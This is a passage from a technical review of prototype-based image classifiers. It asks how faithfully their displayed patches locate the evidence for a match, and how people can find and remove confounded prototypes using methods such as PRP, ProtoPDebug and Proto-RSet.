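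Wolf, Bongratz and colleagues (2023), in *Keep the Faith*, prove with a small example that a cell's position need not match the position of the evidence. Their network has two layers, each of which fills a position with the value diagonally above and to its left. The input is a 3 by 3 picture that is black except for its top left pixel. The first layer moves the bright spot to the centre. The second, which moves two positions at a time, puts it in the bottom right cell of a 2 by 2 grid. Enlarging that grid to the size of the picture would highlight the bottom right, although only the top left pixel mattered.

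Trained networks are probably less extreme, since Luo and colleagues found that the centre of a cell's receptive field influences it most. But nothing in ProtoPNet's training keeps the evidence for a match in the same place as the match. Recent papers still assume that the two coincide. *This Looks Distinctly Like That* (2026) states that the best-matching cell "precisely localizes" the part, and *OPAL* calls the matching patch "the exact evidence" for a prototype's contribution. That is true of the cell, but it is true of the patch only if nothing outside the patch can change the cell.

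### Changing pixels outside the patch

Sacha, Jura and colleagues (2023), in *Interpretability Benchmark for Evaluating Spatial Misalignment of Prototypical Parts Explanations*, measured how much the outside matters. They define the spatial misalignment of a prototype *p* on a picture *x* as

Δ = max ‖sim(*p*, *f*(*x*)) − sim(*p*, *f*(*x*′))‖

where *f* is the network beneath the prototypes, sim gives the similarity map, and *x*′ ranges over all versions of the picture that differ only outside the displayed patch. If Δ is zero, nothing outside the patch affects the match.

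Nobody can try every *x*′, so the researchers searched for bad cases. For each test picture of a bird, they took the prototype with the highest similarity and drew a box around the top 10% of its enlarged map. They adjusted the pixels outside the box in 40 small steps, each chosen to lower that prototype's similarity. In the table, "Box moved" is the share of the area covered by the old and new boxes that lies in only one of them. "Overtaken by" counts the prototypes of other classes that now match better than the original prototype.

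| Model and training | Box moved | Similarity lost | Overtaken by | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProtoPNet, ordinary | 24.0% | 23.7% | 13.5 | 76.4% | 68.2% |
| ProtoPNet, compensated | 8.5% | 1.7% | 1.6 | 76.5% | 74.0% |
| ProtoTree, ordinary | 27.7% | 6.5% | 12.7 | 82.5% | 70.4% |
| ProtoTree, compensated | 20.7% | 1.7% | 6.2 | 82.9% | 78.0% |
| ProtoPool, ordinary | 31.8% | 11.2% | 4.5 | 80.8% | 76.0% |
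| ProtoPool, compensated | 30.0% | 8.4% | 4.1 | 81.2% | 77.4% |
| TesNet, ordinary | 16.0% | 3.4% | 2.9 | 81.6% | 75.8% |
| TesNet, compensated | 9.0% | 0.1% | 0.4 | 82.6% | 81.5% |

ProtoPNet's best match lost nearly a quarter of its similarity although no pixel in the box had changed. All these models used a ResNet-34. With a VGG-16, which has a narrower receptive field, ProtoPNet lost only 7.0%, as expected if the receptive field causes the loss.

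The loss also depends on the similarity formula, so the percentages are hard to compare between models that use different formulas. TesNet, which projects each cell onto the prototype instead of measuring a distance, lost little similarity even when Sacha and colleagues removed its special training terms. ProtoPNet's logarithm is steep near an exact match, so a small change in the cell can look like a large loss. If *d*² rises from 0.1 to 0.2, the similarity falls by 25%.

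These are also worst cases, because the search finds the pixel changes that do the most damage, and such changes wouldn't occur in a real photograph. Replacing a lake with a forest changes the pixels far more, but those changes aren't chosen to do damage, so the effect could be smaller or larger than the figures in the table. The benchmark shows that pixels outside the patch can affect the prototype's response, but not how often they do in ordinary photographs.

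The compensated models had up to two additions to their training. One passes each picture through the network twice, the second time with everything outside the prototype's patch blacked out, and penalises the difference between the two similarity maps:

*L* = ‖*s* − *s*′‖

The other covers random rectangles of the training pictures with grey or noise. The table gives the best combination for each model. Rectangles alone cut ProtoPNet's loss of similarity on birds from 23.7% to 5.0%, but barely changed it on cars (28.4% to 28.3%). Adding the penalty cut the loss on cars to 1.3%. The second pass made training about 40% longer. ProtoPool barely improved. Sacha and colleagues did not try the method on a planted confounder, so we don't know whether a stop-sign model trained with it would have shown its yellow square.

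Ma and colleagues ran the same benchmark on ProtoViT, their transformer model, and concede that it is not entirely immune to the problem. It did only about as well as the convolutional models, which had done poorly.

### Smaller receptive fields

Carmichael and colleagues changed the architecture instead. They calculated that in most earlier prototype models the average cell can draw on 100% of the picture, and that the lowest figure, for a VGG-19, is about 70%. Their model, PixPNet, cuts the network off at an earlier layer, where each cell covers less of the picture. An algorithm calculates each cell's exact receptive field, and the display colours the whole field. Where fields overlap, each pixel is given the highest similarity of any cell that covers it.

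| Network under PixPNet | Average share of the picture a cell can draw on | Accuracy on full bird photographs |
|---|---|---|
| ResNeXt | 100% | 81.8% |
| VGG-19 | 70.4% | 80.1% |
| VGG-16 | 52.5% | 79.8% |
| VGG-13 | 9.7% | 75.3% |

Shrinking the receptive field to half the picture reduced accuracy very little. Shrinking it to about a tenth, roughly a square 70 pixels wide, reduced accuracy by another 4.5 percentage points. Even then, accuracy was within the range of the ProtoPNets that Chen and colleagues tested on full photographs. Carmichael and colleagues also found that the published code for ProtoPNet and its successors uses test accuracy to guide training, which may have inflated the older figures.

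They credit all four versions with locating parts of objects, which is generous. A ResNeXt cell can still draw on the entire photograph, and even half a photograph is too large an area to count as a part of a bird. The VGG-13 version does guarantee, without any test, that a lake outside the matching cell's field did not contribute to that cell's similarity. Pixels inside the field may or may not matter, and a 70-pixel square around a gull's feet, for example, would also include some water.

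To compare displays, Carmichael and colleagues started from random noise and restored the image's pixels in the order of importance given by each display. With VGG-13, the prototype regained its original similarity after 13% of the pixels were restored using PixPNet's display, compared with 84% using the standard one. Much of this advantage is built in, because PixPNet's display colours the whole receptive field and so leaves out no pixels that can affect the cell. The area under the recovery curve, a less strict measure, was 0.97 for PixPNet's display and 0.88 for the standard one.

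Others have taken the same route. *This actually looks like that* (2024) objects that ProtoPNet's cropped patch does not match the receptive field, and puts the prototypes on a network called BagNet, whose cells have small fields. *Keeping Parts Honest* (2026) applies the idea to a vision transformer. Its model compares each part of the object, and each pair of parts, with a prototype of every class. Part *k* adds

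*s* · *w*ₖ · (cos(*f*ₖ, *P*ₖ) − 1)

to the class score, where *f*ₖ describes the part, *P*ₖ is the prototype, *w*ₖ is the share of the object that the part covers, and *s* is a learned scale. A perfect match adds zero and anything worse subtracts. Every term depends only on the patches that the explanation credits it to, so the class score is an exact sum over visible regions. The weights still depend on a correct division of the object into parts.

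### Tracing a similarity back to the pixels

These designs require training a new model. Gautam and colleagues proposed Prototypical Relevance Propagation (PRP), the sharper display they used on the stop signs, for use on ProtoPNets that are already trained. PRP extends layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), the heatmap method that exposed the tag on the horse pictures. It has three steps.

It begins with the prototype's similarity score and assigns all of it to the best-matching cell. Next it divides the score among the *D* numbers in that cell, giving more to those that agree closely with the prototype:

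share of number *c* = γ_c / (γ₁ + γ₂ + … + γ_D),  where γ_c = 1 / ((*z*_c − *p*_c)² + ε)

If three numbers have squared differences of 0.01, 0.1 and 1, their shares are about 90%, 9% and 1%. Finally, LRP passes these shares back through the network to the pixels, counting only positive contributions. On the training photograph that supplied the prototype, projection has made the cell and the prototype identical, so every number gets the same share whether or not it helps distinguish the classes.

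One experiment gives better evidence for PRP than a clearer picture does. Gautam and colleagues pasted the yellow square onto 15% of the stop signs and labelled those pictures as speed limits. In the standard display, only one of the ten speed-limit prototypes seemed to show the square. Removing that prototype raised the accuracy on stop signs with the square only from 1.0% to 6.5%, and refitting the last layer lowered it to 2.5%. PRP marked the square for almost all ten prototypes, which fits the small effect of removing one much better than the standard display does.

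### Leaves that may have been birds

The standard display hid a confounder on the stop signs, and Xu-Darme and colleagues found that it can also raise false alarms. They trained ProtoTree on full photographs of birds and ProtoPNet on cropped ones, then took the 2% of pixels that each display ranked highest. They counted a patch as background if fewer than 5% of those pixels fell on the bird. For SmoothGrad, they multiplied the scores by the pixel values. Each cell of the table gives the figure for the prototypes, then the figure for the matching patches in test pictures.

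| Model | Standard display | SmoothGrad | PRP |
|---|---|---|---|
| ProtoTree, ResNet-50 | 35.4% / 51.9% | 8.7% / 14.5% | 0.5% / 0.5% |
| ProtoPNet, VGG-19 | 15.4% / 23.3% | 11.4% / 19.9% | 10.0% / 16.6% |
| ProtoPNet, ResNet-50 | 2.0% / 8.8% | 1.0% / 6.1% | 1.3% / 8.0% |

In the standard display, over a third of ProtoTree's prototypes appear to represent leaves, branches and sky, but with PRP only one does. The green leaf that separated gray catbirds from black terns in an earlier ProtoTree may have been an error of this kind. The two displays differ less for ProtoPNet, presumably because cropped photographs contain little background to highlight by mistake.

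A deletion test supports the claim that the standard display was wrong. The researchers blanked out the highest-ranked pixels in small steps, up to 2% of the picture, and measured how much similarity remained at the original cell. Averaged over all the steps, ProtoTree's prototypes kept 98% of their similarity with the standard display's ranking, 91% with SmoothGrad's and 77% with PRP's. So the pixels in the displayed patch had little effect on the match.

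Whether ProtoTree ignored the background is less certain. Under the 5% rule, a patch with 90% of its pixels on leaves still counts as being on the bird, so the test can rule out that a prototype responds only to background, but not that it responds to a mix of bird and leaf. The top 2% of pixels also explain only part of the match. The similarity fell below a fifth of its original value only after about 7% of the picture had been removed, and the table doesn't show where the other pixels lay. Pasting the birds onto new backgrounds would have tested this directly. For ProtoPNet with a VGG-19, even PRP placed a tenth of the prototypes on the background, so some of the apparent bias may be real.

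PRP did less well in other tests. When Carmichael and colleagues put pixels back into random noise, PRP beat the standard display on a ResNet-18 (0.95 to 0.88 for the area under the curve) but lost to it on a ResNet-50 (0.34 to 0.42). They had cut both networks off at earlier layers, which PRP wasn't designed for, and adding pixels is a different test from deleting them. Still, PRP's performance relative to the standard display depends on the network, so its heatmaps are weak evidence that a model is unbiased.

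### Attribution that covers most of the picture

Wolf and colleagues start from formal requirements instead. For example, the pixel scores should add up to the quantity they explain, and a pixel with no effect should get zero. They prove that ProtoPNet's display violates both of these requirements and others. Their method, ProtoPFaith, uses Shapley values, which are the basis of SHAP and satisfy all the requirements. It computes an approximate Shapley value for each pixel's contribution to the distance between a prototype and its closest cell. They also drop ProtoPNet's logarithm so that each class score is a weighted sum of distances and pixel scores can be added up across prototypes.

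The displays were tested by removing pixels, in order of importance, from the photographs that the prototypes came from. In every experiment, following ProtoPFaith's ranking changed the distance over a thousand times as much as following the standard display's ranking. On birds, the average change was 3.7 for ProtoPFaith and 0.0004 for the standard display. Part of that gap may come from the removal itself, because ProtoPFaith's top pixels can be scattered over the whole picture, and scattered holes probably disturb a network more than one missing patch does.

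ProtoPFaith's maps cast doubt on the idea that prototypes stand for parts, because they cover most of the picture, including large areas of background. In a model that detects pneumonia on chest X-rays, all the prototypes included general anatomy such as the heart and spine. Wolf and colleagues accept that these explanations are harder to interpret and consider this a necessary trade-off for accuracy. On birds, PRP's small patches and ProtoPFaith's sprawling maps suggest very different locations for a prototype's evidence. Both could be right, since they come from different trained models, but an auditor with one model would have to choose between the two methods.

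Wolf and colleagues call a method faithful if it meets all the requirements, but meeting them doesn't settle the choice. The theorem of Bilodeau and colleagues concerns exactly such methods, whose scores add up and combine linearly, so a high score for the lake would not establish that a small change to the lake alters the match.

PRP, SmoothGrad and ProtoPFaith are post-hoc heatmap methods, with the weaknesses that prototype models were supposed to avoid. *ProtoMask* makes this complaint about prototype methods in general, and responds by cropping the picture to a box around each region that a segmentation model finds. The standard display is also a crude post-hoc heatmap, so the choice for an existing ProtoPNet is between a rough heatmap and a more careful one. A small receptive field, by contrast, limits by design which pixels could have mattered.

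### When a beak matches because of file compression

Even if the display marked exactly the right pixels, it would not show which property of those pixels produced the match. Hoffmann, Fanconi and colleagues (2021), in *This Looks Like That… Does it?*, argue that ProtoPNet's explanations make sense only if the model scores two patches as similar exactly when they look similar to a person. They then show that the model can score patches as similar when they look different to a person, and as different when they look similar.

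In the more realistic of their two experiments, they picked 100 of the 200 bird species at random and saved the training pictures of those species as heavily compressed JPEG files. Compression leaves faint traces that people barely notice. The same confounder could easily arise by accident if pictures of some species came from a different website. In this experiment it was planted, and it has no location because compression affects every patch.

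They trained ProtoPNets on three networks and tested each on pictures compressed in the same pattern and on the originals. They also trained versions with each picture randomly compressed half the time, so that compression no longer predicted the species.

| Network | Compressed half in training: same compression in test | Compressed half in training: no compression in test | Random compression in training: same test compression | Random compression in training: no compression in test |
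|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 80.2% | 44.8% | 74.7% | 76.3% |
| ResNet-34 | 82.1% | 46.1% | 76.6% | 77.7% |
| VGG-19 | 81.1% | 49.6% | 74.6% | 76.3% |

The test pictures of the other 100 species were identical in both tests, so the whole drop came from the compressed species. Accuracy on those species must have fallen by about twice the overall drop, or roughly 63 to 72 percentage points. This intervention leaves little doubt that the models relied on compression.

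The explanations did not reveal this. They showed a sensible match between one bird's head and another's in a compressed picture, but the similarity dropped sharply for the uncompressed version, which looks almost the same to a person. In the examples that Hoffmann and colleagues plot, the best-matching prototypes also changed, so the scores had not simply shrunk together. A more accurate display would not have helped, since it would show a beak whether or not the picture was compressed.

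Hoffmann and colleagues' other experiment showed the opposite failure. They added noise too faint to see, chosen to make a prototype of a bird's head match somewhere else, such as the stomach. With a ResNet-18, this worked for at least one of the five best-matching prototypes on 99.5% of 200 test pictures. Training on noisy pictures cut this to 34.0%, but accuracy fell from 75.8% to 56.3%. Such noise would not occur by chance, so the attack matters less to someone looking for confounders. A milder version of the failure arose without any attack in the model that Gautam and colleagues trained with the yellow square on half the stop signs. Two of its ten prototypes were displayed as patches of a stop sign but also had a high similarity to random noise. *Birds look like cars* (Baniecki and Biecek, 2025) reports that a bird classifier explained by prototypes of cars still reached 85% accuracy.

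### Ways to narrow the gap in meaning

Models trained with random compression performed about equally well on compressed and uncompressed images, and came within two percentage points of ordinary ProtoPNets on the original images. Their similarities also became more stable, though Hoffmann and colleagues say the problem did not disappear. However, someone has to suspect that compression is a problem before adding it to the training.

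PIP-Net uses a broader form of this remedy. It trains on two altered versions of each picture, which teaches the network to ignore whatever the alterations change. If the alterations included compression, PIP-Net would probably resist the JPEG shortcut, but it has no particular protection against differences they leave out.

Comparing two versions of one patch also doesn't directly train the network to assign patches from different birds to the same prototype only when they look alike. The high purity scores suggest that patches sharing a prototype usually do look alike, but *Personalized Interpretability* shows PIP-Net prototypes whose patches depict visibly different things.

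Another approach is to separate the properties that a match could depend on. *An Overview of Prototype Formulations for Interpretable Deep Learning* (2024) describes LucidPPN, which has one set of prototypes for texture, learned from greyscale pictures, and another for colour, learned at low resolution. If a gull's breast matched a colour prototype, a reader would know that its whiteness contributed to the match. The texture prototypes could still respond to compression artefacts.

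Elhadri and colleagues recommend testing each prototype by changing the picture, for instance its colour, and checking whether the prototype still matches. Xu-Darme and colleagues describe earlier work that did this for hue, saturation, contrast, shape and texture. Because the changes apply to the whole picture, the result doesn't depend on how the patch is displayed. Such a test would have exposed the JPEG shortcut if compression had been one of the changes.

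### Which claims for prototypes survive

The claim that the similarity scores are the decision itself holds despite both gaps. Without the compression, the scores fell and the answers changed with them, and the sums in the explanation stayed correct.

The claim that each prototype comes from a real training example is true only in a weaker form. Projection ties a prototype to one cell of one real photograph, but the displayed patch is only an estimate of the pixels behind that cell. With a small receptive field, the patch can firmly bound those pixels. When a match depends on compression, the example is still real, but it doesn't show which of its properties the model compares.

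A mismatch between the displayed patch and what the prototype responds to most weakens the claim that a person can find confounders by inspecting the full list of prototypes. With small receptive fields, the claim could still largely hold for confounders such as a lake or a corner tag, which occupy their own region of the image. A better display would not help with compression, because a complete list of correctly drawn beaks and wings would look the same as the list from a model that doesn't rely on compression.

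## Can people find and remove a confounded prototype?

Inspecting prototypes is only useful if a person who spots a bad one can correct the model. Deleting the bad prototype may not be enough. On the stop signs, the remaining prototypes still carried enough information about the yellow square for a refitted last layer to use it again. Researchers have since looked for better corrections, which differ mainly in how much work they require from the person and how much of the model they retrain.

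### Outlines drawn by a radiologist

In *IAIA-BL*, Barnett, Schwartz and colleagues (2021) wanted a model that describes the margin of a breast mass on a mammogram, because the margin helps doctors decide whether to order a biopsy. They began with an ordinary ProtoPNet. It had high accuracy on validation images, but its prototypes matched regions with no medical relevance. They had only 1,136 images from 484 patients, so they couldn't fix this by adding data.

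Instead, a radiologist outlined the relevant parts of the margin on 30 images. For each outlined image, IAIA-BL adds a penalty to ProtoPNet's training:

Σ (own class) ‖*m* ⊙ *A*ⱼ‖ + Σ (other classes) ‖*s*ⱼ‖

Here *s*ⱼ is the similarity map of prototype *j*, *A*ⱼ is the same map enlarged to the size of the image, and *m* is 1 at irrelevant pixels and 0 at relevant ones. The symbol ⊙ multiplies the two pixel by pixel, and the bars denote the overall size of the result. The formula penalizes prototypes of the image's own class only for matching at irrelevant pixels, and prototypes of other classes for matching anywhere.

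Besides the 30 outlines, radiologists had drawn a rectangle around every mass, and the penalty also applied to matches outside these rectangles. The finished model identified the margin type correctly in 83% of 78 test images. Barnett and colleagues report that the penalty improved the model's accuracy and explanations, and that the model was at least as accurate as an ordinary network trained on the same data.

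It is less clear that the model stopped using confounders. The penalty acts on the enlarged similarity map, so it would not penalize a cell over the mass that also carried information about the type of equipment. Barnett and colleagues evaluate explanations by the share of the map's top 5% of pixels that fall in the relevant region. The penalty trains that same map, so a high score is weak evidence that the model ignores confounders. The test images also came from the same hospital system as the training images, so a confounder tied to that system would have helped the model on both.

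### Rejecting a patch instead of outlining one

Outlines are expensive, and each one applies to a single image. Bontempelli and colleagues developed ProtoPDebug, which asks a person only to accept or reject what a prototype matches. It works in rounds:

1. For each prototype, the person sees the training pictures that it matches best, with the matching regions highlighted.
2. If a region looks like a confounder, the program cuts it out and adds the network's numbers for it to a list of forbidden patches. The person can forbid a patch for one class or for all of them, and can put good patches on a second list to keep.
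3. The model trains further, with penalties for matching forbidden patches and for failing to match the ones to keep.
4. The rounds continue until the person finds nothing to reject.

The penalty for forbidden patches is the forgetting loss,

*L* = (1/*v*) Σ_y max act(*p*, *f*)

where *v* is the number of classes and act is ProtoPNet's similarity. For each class *y*, the maximum runs over the class's prototypes *p* and its forbidden patches *f*, so the loss always targets the worst remaining match. With the constants used here, an exact match has a similarity of 18.4, and the value drops steeply with distance. Bontempelli and colleagues multiply the loss by 100 or 200. The training therefore pushes a prototype hard while it is close to a forbidden patch and hardly at all once it has moved away. The loss for patches to keep has the opposite sign and targets the weakest match.

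Bontempelli and colleagues also show why deleting prototypes often can't replace this retraining. In a model with two prototypes per bird species, both prototypes of one species had learned the same planted square, so deleting them would have left that species with no prototypes. When the researchers added a term that pushed the two apart, one learned the square and the other learned nothing useful. If a confounder predicts the label perfectly, the model can fit the training data without learning much else. The forgetting loss pushes the model to learn a replacement, although the replacement can be another confounder.

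### Squares, branches and elbows

The most controlled test of ProtoPDebug used five bird species from CUB. The researchers added a coloured square at a random position in the training pictures of three species, using a different colour for each. The test pictures had no squares. ProtoPDebug received one example of each square before training began, so nobody had to find the squares.

The model corrected by rejecting one patch did as well on the test pictures as a ProtoPNet trained without any squares. IAIA-BL's penalty did no better than an uncorrected ProtoPNet when it had masks for three pictures, and even with masks for every picture it fell short of the ProtoPNet trained without squares. The researchers tried only four strengths for that penalty, so a better setting may exist. Still, rejecting one patch helped more here than supplying many masks, presumably because the rejection applies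 wherever the patch appears.

This shows that the corrected model could recognise birds without the squares, but a square might still have misled it. One of the stop-sign models did well on clean signs and still made some use of the yellow square. Pasting one species' square onto images of another species would have shown whether the corrected model could still be misled.

The set-up also made correction easier than it would be in a standard ProtoPNet. Bontempelli and colleagues froze the main network at its ImageNet weights, so those layers never learned to encode the squares. Tsoy and Konstantinov found that most confounding enters through these layers when they are trained on confounded data. Bontempelli and colleagues also switched off projection, because it pulled the prototypes towards the confounders. The prototypes were therefore not copies of real training patches, although people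 judged each one by the patches it matched best.

For a test with natural backgrounds, the researchers pasted birds onto the backgrounds of other species and picked the five species whose recognition depended most on the background. In each round, a new group of ten laypeople recruited online judged whether each highlighted patch covered some part of the bird or only background. The program rejected a patch if at least eight of the ten said background. Each picture took six seconds to judge, and the raters agreed 96% of the time.

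The uncorrected model had learned tree branches for two species and sky for a third. Most of these disappeared after the first correction, but the sea became a new confounder for another species. Raters judged 19 of 97 patches to be on the background before any correction, 6 of 74 after the first and 3 of 78 after the second. Every prototype passed after the second correction.

The average F1 score rose from 0.56 to 0.69. F1 combines the share of a model's answers for a class that are right with the share of that class it finds, and a perfect score is 1. Most of the gain came from two species, whose scores rose by 0.26 each, while another's rose by only 0.01. In an earlier version of the experiment, the average rose only to 0.62, and a chain replaced the branches as a confounder, so the size of the benefit seems to vary. If the test pictures had swapped backgrounds, as the dataset's description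 suggests, the rise is good evidence that the model relied less on the background.

This experiment also came closest to discovering unknown confounders, because nobody told the raters to look for branches or sea. But the raters only had to judge whether a prototype was on the bird, which a program could have checked using the bird outlines included in the dataset. They would also have accepted a prototype that matched a bird's head because of file compression.

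The COVID-19 X-ray results are much weaker than they look. The researchers trained on X-rays from the same sources as DeGrave and colleagues and tested on X-rays from Spain. They judged the prototypes themselves, without a radiologist, and rejected only obvious errors, such as prototypes showing arms, elbows or areas outside the body. F1 rose from 0.26 to 0.54 over four rounds, but reached only 0.40 without the loss for patches to keep.

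The test set contained 597 positive and 1,147 negative X-rays. If the reported F1 is an average over the two classes, a model that called every X-ray positive would score 0.26, the same as the uncorrected model, and tossing a coin would score about 0.49. If F1 covers only the positive class, calling every X-ray positive would score 0.51. Either way, the corrected model's 0.54 is barely better than what a model could score without using the X-ray. Bontempelli and colleagues note that the original model gave too many positive answers and the corrected one was more balanced. The corrections may have achieved that without making the model much better at detecting the disease.

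### Choosing among equally good last layers

ProtoPDebug has to retrain the model after each round of feedback. Donnelly and colleagues avoid this with Proto-RSet, which changes only the weights in the last layer. Many different sets of weights give almost the same training loss, so Proto-RSet looks for one that gives the rejected prototype a weight of zero.

It can do this quickly because of the shape of the loss. If *w** is the best list of weights, the loss for a nearby list *w* is approximately

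ℓ(*w*) ≈ ℓ(*w**) + ½ (*w* − *w**)ᵀ *H* (*w* − *w**)

where *H* records how steeply the loss rises in each direction. The researchers usually accept any list whose loss is at most 10% above the best. With two prototypes, the acceptable lists form an ellipse on a sheet of paper, with one weight along each axis. The ellipse is long in directions where the weights can change without doing much harm, and short where small changes matter.

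To reject the prototype on the horizontal axis, the program sets its weight to zero, which leaves only the points on the vertical axis. If that axis crosses the ellipse, every point on it inside the ellipse is an acceptable model that ignores the prototype. If the axis misses the ellipse, every acceptable model uses the prototype. With 1,500 prototypes, the ellipse becomes an ellipsoid in 1,500 dimensions, but the same reasoning applies. Each slice through an ellipsoid is a smaller ellipsoid, so a user can reject one prototype after another and get a new model within seconds.

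When a user removes a prototype, the other weights adjust to compensate. In one example, a prototype's weight roughly doubled when the user removed its neighbour in the list. This keeps accuracy up, but it is a drawback if the prototype that gains weight also responds to the confounder. The network and the remaining prototypes still hold whatever they learned about the confounder, as with the stop signs.

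Proto-RSet also defines an acceptable model by its loss on the training pictures, which contain the confounder. The more the confounder helps on those pictures, the more removing it raises that loss, so the strongest confounders should be the hardest to remove. Donnelly and colleagues recognised part of this problem and raised the tolerance from 10% to 20% for their user study. If no acceptable model remains, the program can add prototypes chosen at random from training patches and try again.

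### Thirty-one people and 1,509 prototypes

Donnelly and colleagues added coloured squares to the training pictures of 100 of the 200 CUB species, with a different colour for each species. They trained many ProtoPNets and chose one that did much better on training pictures than on validation pictures, a sign that it had learned the squares. They judged that 27 of its 1,509 prototypes clearly showed only a square.

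People recruited online were asked to remove all 27 confounded prototypes as quickly as possible. They were paid only if they found at least 10% of the 27 and removed no more than two prototypes that came from pictures without a square. Of the 51 people who finished, 20 did not meet these conditions, which left 31. Only four people earned the bonus for finding all 27 within half an hour.

On average, the 31 participants each removed 80.8 prototypes and took 33.6 minutes. The researchers then applied each participant's choices using four methods. The changes in accuracy are in percentage points, with the standard deviation across participants.

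| Method | Computing time | Change in accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| ProtoPDebug | 93.7 minutes | +0.8 ± 10.4 |
| Weights set to zero | 0.0 minutes | −6.4 ± 2.9 |
| Last layer retrained with a penalty on rejected prototypes | 8.4 minutes | −0.6 ± 0.6 |
| Proto-RSet | 2.1 minutes | −0.5 ± 0.7 |

Proto-RSet's speed matters to anyone who wants to see the effect of each click, and its time covers many updates, while the other methods' times cover only one. But ordinary retraining of the last layer took only 8.4 minutes and gave almost the same accuracy. The main disadvantage of retraining is that its penalty can leave some weight on a rejected prototype, whereas Proto-RSet guarantees a weight of zero.

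Participants removed an average of 80.8 prototypes, about three times the 27 that the researchers considered clearly confounded. At least 53 of those removed, on average, were therefore not among the 27. Some may have shown a square together with part of a bird, and removing those could have been sensible. However, the payment rules set no limit on removing good prototypes from pictures that contained a square, so the study can't show how precisely people separate bad prototypes from good ones.

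The study also didn't test whether people would notice a confounder nobody had mentioned. The participants knew they were looking for coloured patches and had a financial reason to find them. In Adebayo and colleagues' study of heatmaps, one group knew nothing about a possible spurious cue. A similar group in this study could have looked at the prototypes and said whether they would trust the model.

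The biggest gap in the published results is that they don't measure how much the models still relied on the squares after the removals. The validation pictures contained no squares, so accuracy on them could stay the same whether or not a square would still change the model's answer. One might have expected a successful correction to raise accuracy on these pictures, because the researchers chose the model for doing poorly on them. Proto-RSet left accuracy about half a point lower. ProtoPDebug's results varied so widely that some of its models must have improved considerably while others got much worse.

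Donnelly and colleagues checked which prototypes remained, using the choices of one participant who had found all 27. They counted 7 prototypes that still focused mostly on a square after Proto-RSet and 21 after ProtoPDebug. The 7 remained because the participant hadn't rejected them. But this count relies on the standard display, which failed to show the yellow square on the stop signs. The researchers could have measured the model's reliance on the squares by pasting one species' square onto other birds and counting how often the model's answer changed to that species. Nauta and colleagues ran this kind of test on their skin photographs, and it gave far stronger evidence of a repair.

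### A prototype the model could not do without

Donnelly and colleagues also tried Proto-RSet on photographs of skin lesions in seven categories. They judged that ten of their model's 21 prototypes either missed the lesion or duplicated another prototype, and they removed nine of the ten. Accuracy on test pictures rose from 70.4% to 71.0%.

Proto-RSet displayed a warning that removing the tenth prototype, which also looked confounded, would make the training loss unacceptable. When the researchers removed it anyway and repeated the other removals, accuracy fell to 57.9%. They present the warning as protection against an unreasonable request.

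Accuracy fell by 12.5 points when the model lost this prototype, and there are two possible explanations. The prototype may have responded to a real sign of disease that the display had misplaced, in which case keeping it was right. Or it may have responded to a confounder that also appeared in the test pictures, as the source tag did in the horse photographs, in which case accuracy should also fall without it. Because the model depended so heavily on this prototype, it is more urgent to find out what it responds to. Testing the model on photographs from another clinic, or on edited copies of these ones, could distinguish the two explanations.

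### The cost of correcting a heatmap

People can correct ordinary classifiers in a similar way by marking where the heatmap should be blank. Ross, Hughes and Doshi-Velez (2017), in *Right for the Right Reasons*, introduced a loss for this, which Viviano and colleagues later tested on X-rays. It adds the following term to the usual training loss:

λ Σₙ Σ_d [*A*ₙ_d · ∂/∂*x*ₙ_d (Σₖ log *ŷ*ₙₖ)]²

Here *A*ₙ_d is 1 if someone has marked pixel *d* of picture *n* as irrelevant and 0 otherwise, and *ŷ*ₙₖ is the predicted probability of class *k*. The term grows when the output is sensitive to a marked pixel, so training reduces that sensitivity.

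The new loss was tested on handwritten digits with a small grey square in a random corner. The shade of grey indicated the digit in the training pictures but was random in the test pictures. An ordinary network's test accuracy was 55%, compared with 96% for the same network on digits without squares. With masks marking the squares, the new loss restored accuracy to that level. Because the test shades were random, this is direct evidence that the network no longer relied on them.

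Researchers can easily make masks for squares they placed themselves, but somebody has to draw the masks for a mammogram. In a simpler experiment, Ross and colleagues needed about 1,000 masks, or 5% of the dataset, to change which rule the network followed, though 50 were enough if every training batch included them. ProtoPDebug needed only one example of each coloured square.

Correcting a prototype model requires someone to inspect the prototypes, though, and how long this takes depends on how obvious the confounder is. At six seconds per patch, one person would have needed about 25 minutes for all three rounds of the natural-background test, which covered only ten prototypes. Participants in the Proto-RSet study spent little more than a second on each of their 1,509 prototypes, which may be enough to spot a bright square. At six seconds per picture and five pictures per prototype, inspecting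 all 1,509 would take more than 12 hours.

Ross and colleagues also describe a version that needs no masks. It trains one network, marks the pixels with the largest gradients as irrelevant, and then trains a second network that has to rely on something else. On the digits with grey squares, the second network recovered the full accuracy. An expert would choose between a few networks instead of reading a long list of patches, and wouldn't need to suspect the squares beforehand. But these were tiny networks with two hidden layers, and in Viviano and colleagues' X-ray experiments, the version with masks did no better than ordinary training. Saving the expert effort may not matter if the correction fails on realistic images.

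### Splitting a mixed prototype

Accepting or rejecting a prototype works badly when it matches beaks in some pictures and lakes in others. Rejecting it loses the beak, and keeping it leaves the lake. *Personalized Interpretability* offers a way to divide such a prototype in PIP-Net. The user sorts its patches into two groups, A and B, and the program makes a copy of the prototype. It then trains the original to respond to group A and the copy to group B, by minimising

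−log(*p*) for patches in A and −log(*p*′) for patches in B

where *p* and *p*′ are their activations. Because PIP-Net's prototypes compete at each location, raising one activation tends to lower the other. A third term keeps both low on patches that belong to neither group. The rest of the network stays frozen, and afterwards the program briefly retrains the weights that connect the two prototypes to the classes.

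The program also suggests which prototypes to split by looking for separate clusters among the patches that each one matches. Fifty-four people tried the method on birds, cars or pets, and most took six to ten minutes to review ten suggested prototypes. They agreed that 92% of the suggested bird prototypes were mixed, and judged 88% of the resulting splits more consistent. For pets, the figures were 71% and 80%. In a separate automatic test on birds, splitting ten prototypes raised purity from 0.84 to 0.90 and left accuracy at 84.3%. On computer-generated birds, accuracy fell as the number of splits grew.

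The experiments did not include a planted confounder, but splitting could help with removal, because a user could separate the lake from the beak and then reject only the lake. Splitting would not have helped when every stop sign carried the yellow square, because sorting whole patches into two groups can't separate features that always occur together.

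## Which kind of explanation does better on the same test?

Researchers have mostly tested heatmaps and prototype models on different images, with different confounders and measures, so the results can't be compared directly. A few studies have each tested heatmaps and built-in explanations under the same protocol, using computer-generated birds, X-rays with planted confounders, or people recruited online.

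### Birds with removable parts

*FunnyBirds* (Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and Roth, 2023) introduces a dataset that lets researchers measure which parts of an image an explanation should mark. Each image shows a cartoon bird with five parts: beak, wings, feet, eyes and tail. There are 26 versions of these parts in total, including four beaks and nine tails, and each of the 50 species has its own combination. The background contains random objects, and the lighting and viewpoint vary.

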